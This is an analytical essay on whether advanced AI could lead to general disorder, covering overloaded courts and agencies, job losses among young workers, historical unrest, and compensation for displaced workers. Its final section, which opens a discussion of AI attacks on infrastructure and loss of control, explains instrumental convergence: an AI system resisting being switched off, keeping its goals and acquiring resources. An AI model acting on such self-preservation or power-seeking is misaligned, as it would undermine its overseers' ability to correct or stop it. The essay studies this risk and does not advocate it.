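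The first change is that AI reduces the time, skill or money needed for many actions. Hammond compares it to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes, which would then no longer protect privacy, even if nobody broke a lock. Many rules are vulnerable in the same way because they work only while exploiting them takes a lot of effort. Suing someone used to take a lawyer or weeks of study, and hiding income took a good accountant.

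Agencies and courts then become overloaded because they work at human speed. For 2032–35, Hammond forecasts that some US regulators will receive so many requests that they stop responding, as a website does in a denial-of-service attack. He also expects AI accountants to complicate everyone's taxes, the tax authority to audit a shrinking share of returns, and AI-assisted lawsuits to swamp the courts. The Senate filibuster, procurement rules, judicial review and public-sector unions slow reform.

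People then turn to private substitutes. AI arbitrators settle commercial disputes in an afternoon, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras, and platforms replace inspectors in vouching for the safety of food and workplaces. Switching makes sense for each person, but together these choices "pick away at many basic government functions".

Finally, by the 2040s, the countries in Hammond's story have become police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. The United States is a patchwork of private jurisdictions. Few people go outside the secure zones without private security, and militias threaten the countryside. That would clearly be general disorder, but in this story superintelligence arrives only afterwards, around 2045.

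The last step is the weakest, because private substitutes usually depend on a working state. Arbitration works because a court will enforce the award, and a camera that recognises a burglar is of limited use if nobody can arrest him. Many well-governed countries already have private schools, private guards and a great deal of arbitration. Private provision becomes dangerous when it takes away money or political support that the state needs for work nobody else will do. Hammond does explain how this could happen, with tax revenue falling as income shifts from labour to capital and accountants get better at hiding it.

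In *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, a later list of claims from the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond treats "state collapse / regime change" as a single likely result of an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI-driven progress in AI). But a regime can change without the state collapsing. Spain went from dictatorship to democracy in the 1970s while its tax offices and power stations kept working. Evidence that technology changes regimes therefore does not by itself show that it causes disorder.

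Hammond also thinks Congress would have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt was president. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply, *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, agrees with much of the argument about regime change but not with this claim. He thinks Congress could get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react. If he is right, a slow legislature alone wouldn't bring down a government whose agencies have the power to act.

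### Printing, taxis and the Arab Spring

Hammond's most dramatic historical example in support of the argument is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. He argues that it came just as printed output was taking off, and that cheap print spread dissent, made people aware of neighbours who thought differently, and helped religious radicals find each other and organise against the Church.

By then the printing press was about two centuries old. If AI took that long to unsettle governments, they would have plenty of time to adapt, so the analogy works only with a separate argument that AI will spread much faster. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, after the fighting had started. The more usual date is 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced censorship. On either date, the quarrel between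 Parliament and Crown helped to free the press, and the freer press then fed the quarrel. Nor did printing always bring down governments, since Venice was one of Europe's great printing centres and its republic lasted until 1797.

The example does show that a society can go through years of war while it adjusts to a new way of spreading ideas. But Hammond also credits printing with helping to build the modern nation-state, which had far more power to tax and administer than the kingdoms before it. If AI followed the same pattern, a period of disorder would lead to stronger government.

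Ride-hailing is a better example of rapid change. Hammond says that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Apps such as Uber made it easy to find a driver and to check quality through ratings. The difficulty of doing these things had been much of the reason for regulating taxis. He concludes that control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

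New York's taxi regulator lost most of its market to ride-hailing but regained much of its authority within a few years. The city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, and its taxi commission then set minimum pay for the drivers. Passengers could get a ride throughout, although ride-hailing ruined many taxi owners and provoked violence in some cities. By the definitions used here, this was disruption. The case would be a closer parallel to Hammond's forecast if hundreds of agencies had lost authority at the same time, because they would have competed for the same legislators, lawyers and money to regain it.

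The closest precedent for mass unrest is the internet's part in the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. Social media made protests easier to organise, and rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt. But Egypt's army and ministries kept functioning, while Libya and Syria fell into civil war. These countries had broadly the same technology, so most of the difference in outcomes must come from something else, such as whether the army held together. Hammond himself points out that China's leaders studied the revolts and then invested more in internet surveillance.

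The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes AI as another stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago, with consequences that nobody can predict. That is a fairer use of history than treating any one of these cases as a forecast. The cases make it plausible that easier communication and coordination can unsettle governments, but they don't show how often this happens.

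### The narrow corridor

Hammond later expanded on the choice between hardening and losing authority in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. A state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan", and one strong enough to suppress society is a "despotic Leviathan".

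AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. If governments make better use of it, they gain more power to monitor and control people. If individuals, companies and criminals adopt it faster, the state may lose the ability to enforce its rules and the legitimacy that leads people to follow them voluntarily. Bullock and colleagues examine these effects at three levels.

**Individual officials.** Governments mostly use software for simple, repeatable decisions. AGI could act as an "artificial bureaucrat" and make decisions that require judgement. The US tax authority, for example, audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software. A more capable system could consider their circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI official. The most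 important effect for disorder is that if many agencies use the same model, it could make the same harmful decision in all of them.

Many government agencies could become large automated systems with few officials who deal with the public. Such systems would be faster and more predictable, but a handful of people could control them, so the danger is mainly despotism.

**Democratic processes.** AI could simulate each citizen's preferences in a "digital twin" that answers government consultations or even votes on the citizen's behalf. This might give governments far more information about what people want, but anyone who manipulated the twins could distort that information. A government that acted on false preferences could lose its legitimacy while its services still worked.

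Only the absent Leviathan counts as disorder, since a despotic state keeps order. Several of Hammond's own examples point towards despotism, which complicates his case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government passed the Patriot Act and tightened airport security. Hammond considers this an over-reaction and notes that the measures outlasted the fear. China also tightened control in response to the Arab Spring. In the *Ninety-Five Theses*, he adds that giving everyone powerful AI could increase the demand for surveillance. The stronger the evidence that governments tighten control when threatened, the less likely it is that they will simply lose the ability to govern.

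Hardening state control can also fail to prevent disorder. The Syrian government's crackdown in 2011 helped turn protests into a civil war. A state that tries to control everything with a divided army and little money may therefore still end in disorder, but later.

Hammond expects the state in liberal democracies to lose power, on balance, relative to the rest of society. Constitutional rights limit what governments may monitor, while private organisations face fewer limits and adopt AI faster. For instance, if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the US Constitution would still protect a suspect from self-incrimination, but an employer could analyse a recording of his face without his knowledge. The argument depends on powerful AI being cheap and widely available. A superintelligence that only one government or a few companies could run would be much more likely to concentrate power than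 to leave society without a functioning state.

### The load on the courts

People can already measure the overload step, and US federal courts are a good place to look because they record every case and have little room to expand. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) compares them with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that temporarily closed to new stories in 2023 after AI-written ones helped push submissions to five times the usual number. Unlike a magazine, which can stop taking submissions or hire editors, federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships.

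Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer brought around 11% of the cases for about two decades, but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. There was essentially no rise in patent or securities cases, which require sustained expertise. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a very similar increase, from 11.3% to 16.9%, which persisted after he allowed for earlier trends.

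*Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports 27,370 of these cases in 2023, 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in 2026 by May. If the 2026 count starts in October, as the courts' fiscal year does, the annual pace is roughly 44,000 to 50,000. Growth would then have slowed from 32% in 2025 to between 6% and 21%, which is still fast but doesn't look explosive.

The number of cases understates the work. Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a court records in each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its average before generative AI. The cases weren't finishing any faster. Other parties also bear legal costs. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a law firm's finding that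 employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025.

To check whether AI contributed to this rise, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial AI-text detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone got access to the same models at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

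Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Household debt grew to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't pay a lawyer either. The largest jump came in 2025, when the federal government was dropping consumer and civil rights enforcement, which left more people to sue for themselves. The response also says that Shah and Levy's own data show the share rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, whereas Shah and Levy cite research that found it stable through that recession. Until someone resolves this conflict, it is hard to know how unusual the recent rise is.

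The response is less persuasive when it objects that nobody had benchmarked the detector on legal text. The complaints from before generative AI provide such a test, and the detector wrongly flagged only one in 800. The detector may still miss AI text that people have reworded. Applying the 18% flagged rate to the 41,490 cases in 2025 gives about 7,500, or roughly half of the increase since 2023. Undetected AI use or another cause must explain the other half, and some of the flagged plaintiffs would have sued without AI. AI is probably a substantial cause of the surge, but there is no good reason to attribute all of it to AI.

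Courts are also still distinguishing strong cases from weak ones, and good formatting and plenty of citations evidently do little to help the weak ones. *Artificial Access to Justice*, which appears to be another version of Cohen-Sasson's study, reports that plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints win no more often, and that judges are more likely to dismiss their cases, at earlier stages.

Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The extra 14,000 or so self-represented cases since 2023 equal just under 5% of that number. State courts handle far more cases, around 100 million a year according to an estimate cited in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025). Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts because fees are lower and rules simpler,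 but their data cover only federal courts.

The direction of Hammond's forecast looks right, and the first signs have come several years before the date he gave. A 5% increase is a staffing problem and is still far from enough to stop courts from functioning, but several more years of such increases would be serious in a system that can't easily add judges.

### Comments, benefits and fraud

Other parts of government face similar problems. US agencies generally have to invite public comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. This process was vulnerable to floods of fake comments before generative AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 plan to repeal "net neutrality" rules for internet providers were fake. The fake comments didn't stop the Federal Communications Commission from repealing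 the rules, but they made the consultation close to useless as a guide to public opinion. Generative AI makes this worse because it can write fake comments without the repeated wording that helps investigators spot them.

A rise in benefit claims is harder to interpret. If AI helps people claim money they are entitled to, the state has more work and higher costs, but the law is working as intended, unlike in cases of fraud. Counts of attempted fraud would be misleading, because AI can increase both the number of attempts and the share that officials detect. The share of spending that goes to fraudsters is a better measure. To attribute a change in that share to AI, researchers would need a long baseline like Shah and Levy's and a way to recognise AI-assisted claims.

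### What governments gain

Governments can also use AI, and easier access to information has often made them stronger. Hammond cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. The bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph allowed politicians to monitor distant officials. This counts against the prediction that the state would weaken, and it is better evidence than the story of the printing press because the technologies reached different areas at different times, so places can be compared. More recently, electronic payments have made economic activity much easier for governments to see and, according to Bullock and colleagues, have helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India.

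The US government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses of AI across its departments and agencies, including extracting information from documents, sorting public comments, detecting fraud and planning emergency responses. These uses address several of the burdens in Hammond's forecast. Most of the listed uses produced or simplified data, or supported human decisions. Bullock and colleagues found no agents completing varied, complex tasks on their own. At that time, therefore, AI was helping officials without much reducing the number of decisions they had to make.

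An accurate model isn't enough if the agency using it doesn't change its procedures. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department was then slow and inconsistent in acting because it had no clear process for following up. Criminals using AI to set up such firms wouldn't have to wait for a comparable procedure.

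The rules for public-sector AI are therefore part of the dispute. Hammond argues that extra layers of process and oversight raise the risk of systemic government failure by slowing adoption. Mowshowitz replies that systemic failure would be inevitable without such policies. Both risks are real, and the balance probably depends on the task. Slowly adopting software that sorts court filings delays the work, but software that stops people's benefits can do great harm before anyone notices if it is rolled out hastily. Courts elsewhere have begun to write rules. Brazil's National Council of Justice, for example, set up a working group to regulate generative AI across the national judiciary (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026). Courts need such rules before they can safely use AI to clear backlogs.

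### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views predict more filings, so the test is whether decisions keep up. If docket entries double again by 2029 while the median time to a ruling stays flat and appeal courts overturn no more decisions than before, the courts' capacity has grown as fast as their workload. If waiting times instead double and judges begin to dismiss whole categories of cases unread, Hammond's second step has happened. Shorter waiting times with more reversals would also be a warning, because they would suggest that courts had sacrificed quality for speed.

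The number of AI tools a government owns is also a poor guide to its capacity. A better test would compare tax offices or benefit agencies that adopt AI early with similar ones that adopt it late, as Mastrorocco and Teso did with the telegraph. If the early adopters make more correct decisions per official and lose less money to fraud, AI is strengthening the state. If appeals, procurement or missing procedures keep them from doing any better, that would be evidence against the optimistic view.

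Growth in private arbitration or security would be weak evidence that governments were losing the ability to govern unless public authority also shrank. The best measure is probably the share of taxes owed that the government collects. On Hammond's account, this share should fall as AI makes income easier to hide. If AI mainly strengthens the state, the share should hold steady or rise. A sustained fall of several percentage points in many countries, without a tax cut or recession to explain it, would be strong evidence for the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern, because a state without revenue eventually can't pay its police, judges or engineers. A rise would be evidence against disorder, though if intrusive surveillance caused it, the country might be becoming despotic.

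## Whether loss of work would lead to unrest

Millions of people can lose their livelihoods even if the government still collects its taxes. This would lead to general disorder only if AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared, the people who lost out went uncompensated, and their losses caused unrest across much of a country. Economists now track AI's effect on jobs almost monthly. The evidence on unrest is older and concerns the effects of threshing machines, budget cuts, imports and industrial robots, all of which changed far less than superintelligence would.

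### Employment up to December 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Yet unemployment fell to 4%. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) explains that unemployment can fall while jobs are lost because tighter immigration and the retirement of the baby boomers mean fewer people are competing for work. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Layoffs are also historically low.

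The unemployment rate can stay low because people have given up looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the US labour force shrank by about a million in a year. But the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, and it would have risen if more people were giving up. AI is also creating some manual work. The rush to build data centres helped construction firms add 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 between January and October, after both had cut jobs in 2025.

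The best evidence that AI is reducing anyone's employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with June 2026. Employment grew 6% overall and 4% even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). On data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

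Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing more of them. Older workers show no comparable gap. People who were never hired are probably harder to organise than laid-off factory workers, because they have no workplace in common.

The number of missing jobs is still small, at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. The national figure may be lower. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate is compatible with zero.

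### AI or remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers remote work as a rival explanation. Managers find it harder to supervise and train a beginner they seldom meet, which makes an experienced recruit more attractive. The jobs a language model can help with are mostly jobs people can do from home, and the rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore include the effects of remote work in its estimate.

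Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimate the two together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

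The timing also fits remote work better than AI. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

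Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. Allowing for remote work only reduces the gap they find between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 percentage points to 15, and there is a gap even in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They also note that exposed occupations had lost their pandemic gains by late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. Education is a bigger problem for them, because allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap from 18 points to 9. They can't tell whether that share reflects a separate shock to graduates or the effect of language models, which are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books.

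The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI can then take over.

Unemployment among young US graduates has risen over the past three years, but a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to other workers, according to the summary in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is an unlikely cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same split between exposed and unexposed jobs in occupations with few graduates.

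AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners in some occupations, though nobody has separated its effect from that of remote work. Nothing in the data up to December 2026 resembles mass displacement of workers.

### Whether new jobs would come in time

Past technologies removed jobs and later created others, often in companies that didn't exist when the losses began. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses US Census data from 1978 onwards to separate jobs at existing firms from jobs at new ones, and argues that losses show up before gains because the new jobs are often at new firms. The ADP study mostly follows a fixed set of firms and includes few very small ones, so it could miss some of the new work. A few years of falling employment in exposed occupations would therefore not prove that new jobs will never come.

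Rost and Stephany's own experiment indicates that jobs needing judgement and knowledge of the context are safer for now. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity and randomly varied the kind of work. For tasks that needed such judgement and knowledge, managers were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both experienced people and beginners over the next two years.

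The protection lasts only as long as AI is worse than people at complex work, and superintelligence would by definition be better at nearly all of it. Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them where they are most valuable and leave other work to people, even if machines could do that better too. By this argument, people would still have some paid work, but the wage might be too low to live on, and the argument gets weaker as machines become cheaper.

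### A scenario for 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* spread widely among investors in February 2026. The essay calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction" and takes the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, US unemployment is 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. Workers who lose their jobs or fear losing them spend less, so other companies lose sales and also replace staff with AI. Mortgages and private loans that assumed steady professional incomes begin to look unsafe.

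A worked example in the essay shows where its argument is weak. A company that paid $100 million for staff and $5 million for AI now pays $70 million and $20 million. The workers lose $30 million, but half of it becomes income for AI companies and their suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity. The other half becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain this money spend less of it than the workers did. That is quite possible, because rich shareholders save a lot, but the argument also requires the government and the central bank to do too little about the fall in spending for two years.

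The best-known reply came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a trading firm, who compared the essay with real-time economic data, according to Fortune (2026). Such data can show that the spiral hadn't started in February 2026, which Citrini Research also says, but not whether it will start in 2027. The essay has layoffs beginning in early 2026, but actual layoffs had stayed very low through November. In the essay, unemployment doesn't jump until 2027, so a rate of 4% doesn't refute it yet.

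The scenario is also much milder than its reputation. US unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982 and 10% in 2009, and the country got through both. The unrest in the essay consists of growing demonstrations, including a three-week blockade of two AI companies' offices, while Congress argues over how to pay displaced workers. The essay states that "repricing is not the same as collapse". Even if the whole scenario came true, the result would be disruption rather than collapse, unless its last part led to something worse.

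### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The closest historical match to the unrest feared from AI unemployment is the Swing riots, which began in the English countryside in 1830. Farm labourers burned hayricks, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines, often after sending letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing grain by hand had been their main winter work, and the machines needed far fewer people.

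Historians had variously blamed the riots on bad weather, poor relief and the enclosure of common land. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the effect of threshing machines. They used farm advertisements in newspapers to find where the machines had spread, then compared those places with records of about 3,000 incidents. Parishes with machines were roughly twice as likely to have a riot as parishes without them.

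This alone wouldn't prove that machines caused riots, because farmers who bought them may also have treated labourers worse. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at how suitable each parish's soil was for wheat, since threshing machines were mainly useful for wheat and the soil's suitability long predated disputes over machines. Parishes with good wheat soil had more machines and more riots. This method assumes that wheat soil affected riots only through the machines, which is debatable, since large wheat farms also left many labourers idle in winter. The result is still much better evidence than a simple correlation between machines and riots.

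The effect was weaker near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other jobs. This finding is more relevant to superintelligence than the riots themselves, because the calming effect would disappear if AI took over the other jobs too.

Troops and magistrates put down the Swing riots within months, and the courts had 19 people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The Duke of Wellington's government fell in November 1830, mainly over its refusal to reform Parliament, and reform followed in 1832. Taxes, courts and the army kept working throughout, so the riots count as disruption by the definitions used here.

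### Budget cuts and unrest

In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to 2008 and compared the counts with changes in government spending. Years with spending cuts of at least 5% of national output had roughly twice as many incidents as years in which spending rose.

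Ponticelli and Voth found a link between spending cuts and unrest even after they compared each country with itself over time, removed shocks that hit all of Europe in the same year, and allowed for economic growth. Allowing for growth matters because governments often cut spending in a recession, and the recession itself might anger people. For part of the period, records of protesters' demands also helped them separate protests about cuts from the rest. The design is weaker than the one for threshing machines because no factor like soil determines which countries cut their budgets. A government that expects trouble may also postpone its cuts, which would make the measured effect too small.

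The number of incidents doubled, but only from one or two a year per country to about three, and most were demonstrations and strikes, which democracies are designed to handle. Still, the result supports the compensation step of the argument. If people protest more when a government withdraws support than when the economy merely shrinks, compensating those who lose out should prevent a good deal of unrest.

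### Votes for radical parties

Most people who lose work to machines or imports today do not riot, but some of them vote differently. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that voters moved towards the ends of the political spectrum in US districts hit harder by Chinese import competition. Among these districts, those with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Local job losses might have had American causes, so the study used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise in US imports that was driven by changes in China.

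Frey, Berger and Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in areas with more industrial robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had stopped growing in the years before the election. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so a very small shift in votes would have changed the result.

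In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries. Far-right parties increased their vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis. Ordinary recessions, and severe ones without a banking crisis, had no similar effect. In Citrini Research's scenario, the failing loans and mortgages may therefore be a greater political risk than the layoffs.

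Voting for a radical party is a different kind of act from rioting, not a milder or earlier form of it, and adding the two together as "instability" hides the difference. A radical vote can replace violence by giving angry people a peaceful way to change the government. It can also put into office someone who weakens the courts or the electoral system, which would probably make the state more despotic.

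Unemployment seems to be a poor predictor of state breakdown. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone and colleagues tried to predict, two years ahead, the civil wars and democratic collapses that occurred between 1955 and 2003. They got over 80% right with four factors: the type of regime, infant mortality, wars in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against a minority. Partial democracies with bitter factional politics were by far the most at risk. Rich, stable democracies hardly ever broke down, although many had periods of high unemployment in those years.

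### Mass unemployment without collapse

About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. The banking system nearly failed, and hungry people marched and sometimes rioted, but the federal government came out of the decade larger and stronger. In Greece, unemployment passed 27% in 2013, and more than half of young people in the labour market were out of work. Greeks held mass protests, a neo-Nazi party entered parliament and a radical left party later won power. Ministries, hospitals and power stations kept operating on much smaller budgets.

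Germany is the standard example of the political danger of mass unemployment. Close to a third of its workers were unemployed in 1932, and within a year Hitler was dismantling democracy. The political effects were catastrophic, but the state that emerged was brutally effective. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the Nazi vote grew more in places where the government's tax rises and spending cuts hit harder. Studies of the same elections find that unemployed workers tended to turn to the Communists, so the Nazis gained much of their support from people who had kept their jobs and feared losing what they had.

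South Africa gives less reason for optimism. Very high unemployment seems to have made the country more prone to unrest, although it took a political dispute to trigger it. Official unemployment has been above 30% for years, and in July 2021 riots and looting killed more than 350 people after a former president, Jacob Zuma, went to prison. The violence was mostly in two provinces, but it shut ports, factories and a major motorway. The government sent in the army and regained control in about two weeks. The state also pays social grants to more than a third of the population, and without them the situation would probably be worse.

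Losing work may even make people less likely to take political action. In the early 1930s, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers became withdrawn, although the researchers had half expected unemployment to make them more radical. Despite having far more free time, they borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in clubs and politics. One village can't settle the question, but this finding is a reason to doubt that unrest rises steadily with the number of unemployed.

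### Who would pay the losers

If AI makes a country much richer, the country could easily afford to compensate everyone who loses out. Citrini Research puts labour's share of US output at 56% in 2024. If output tripled and people earned nothing from work, replacing all their old earnings would take 56 parts out of 300, or 19% of output. France already spends more than 30% of its output on pensions, health and other social programmes.

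However, workers may lose income before the economy becomes much richer. If half of labour income disappeared while output had grown by only 10%, replacing all the lost income would take 28 out of every 110 units of output, or about 25%, on top of existing government spending. Governments would also need new taxes, because most depend heavily on taxing wages. In the Citrini scenario, US federal revenue is 12% below forecast just as the need for benefits rises sharply.

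The US government has compensated workers for some job losses much more generously than for others. When unemployment rose to nearly 15% in spring 2020, Congress quickly added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and most people who received them got more than they had earned at work. In areas hurt by competition from Chinese imports, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of lost earnings. The difference may be partly because the pandemic hit everywhere at once and nobody could blame the people who lost their jobs, while imports hurt particular towns slowly and gave the rest of the country cheaper goods.

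Job losses from AI could follow either pattern. If AI gradually shuts young people out of first jobs, as the payroll data suggest, the people affected will be scattered and easy to ignore. Sudden layoffs among well-paid professionals, who vote and know how to lobby, would probably bring a fast response.

A deeper problem is that people who lost their work would also lose bargaining power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolution. Workers could also strike, and governments needed them as soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, the threats of revolution and strikes would be much weaker. People would still have the vote, and in a democracy where most of them had lost their earnings it would give them considerable power, because they would be a majority, unlike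 the people who lost out from trade. The outcome would then depend on whether elections still decided who held power.

Oil states show how much politics matters, because their governments also rely on income that takes few workers to produce. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it saves the money in a fund for the whole population. Kuwait pays its citizens generously but gives them far less say in government than Norway does. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family has kept much of the wealth while most people have remained poor. This is a dreadful outcome, but it has continued for decades without general disorder. If people have too little power to win compensation, they may also have too little power to threaten the state, and the result would be disempowerment rather than disorder.

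Whether displaced workers are compensated would also depend on where they live. A US tax on AI companies could pay displaced Americans, but it would do nothing for programmers in Bangalore. In Citrini Research's scenario, India loses much of an IT services industry that exports more than $200 billion a year. Its currency then falls 18%, and it starts talks with the International Monetary Fund. A government in that position would need to compensate more people with less money, and it couldn't easily tax the foreign companies that had taken the business.

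### If most human labour lost its value

The best studies of unrest and voting all compare places that a shock hit hard with places that it hit lightly. This lets them separate cause from coincidence, but none of them can measure what happens when a shock hits everywhere. Such a shock would also change prices, taxes, national politics and the mood of the whole country, which a comparison between two parishes or districts leaves out. The threshing-machine result therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of a much larger shock.

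Some of the differences would make unrest worse. English labourers near manufacturing towns could move to other work, and the government could pay its troops because the rest of the economy carried on. Greek families got by partly on grandparents' pensions, which other people's work helped to pay for. If nearly everyone's labour lost its value in a few years, few relatives or regions would be unaffected and able to help. Replacing lost wages might not be enough either, since the people of Marienthal also missed the structure that work had given their days.

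Other differences could make unrest less likely. In the Depression, factories stood idle and the country was poorer. With superintelligence, output would probably be higher than ever, so a government could provide food, housing and electricity for everyone if it controlled enough of that output. Losing a job would also carry less shame if almost nobody had one.

The evidence suggests that more protests and more radical politics are likely if AI removes work quickly, and that riots are quite likely where people get no help. The evidence for general disorder is much weaker in a rich democracy that compensates people who lose out. The danger looks greatest in countries that have bitterly divided, half-democratic governments and depend on exports AI can replace. They would have the least money for compensation, and states with that kind of government broke down most often even before AI.

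## Whether attackers or uncontrolled AI systems would disable essential services

Unemployment spreads through millions of separate decisions by employers, but one successful attack could cut off a city's electricity in an afternoon. People could use AI to attack infrastructure or spread a disease (misuse), or a misaligned AI system could act against human interests without being told to (loss of control). A hospital that loses its computers is equally badly off either way. Criminals, however, already have motives and often lack skill. A very capable AI system would have the skill, but it is much less clear why it would attack anyone.

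### Why an AI system might seek power

The standard answer is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Bostrom's examples: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to raise a company's profits would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it, even without anything like fear or hatred.

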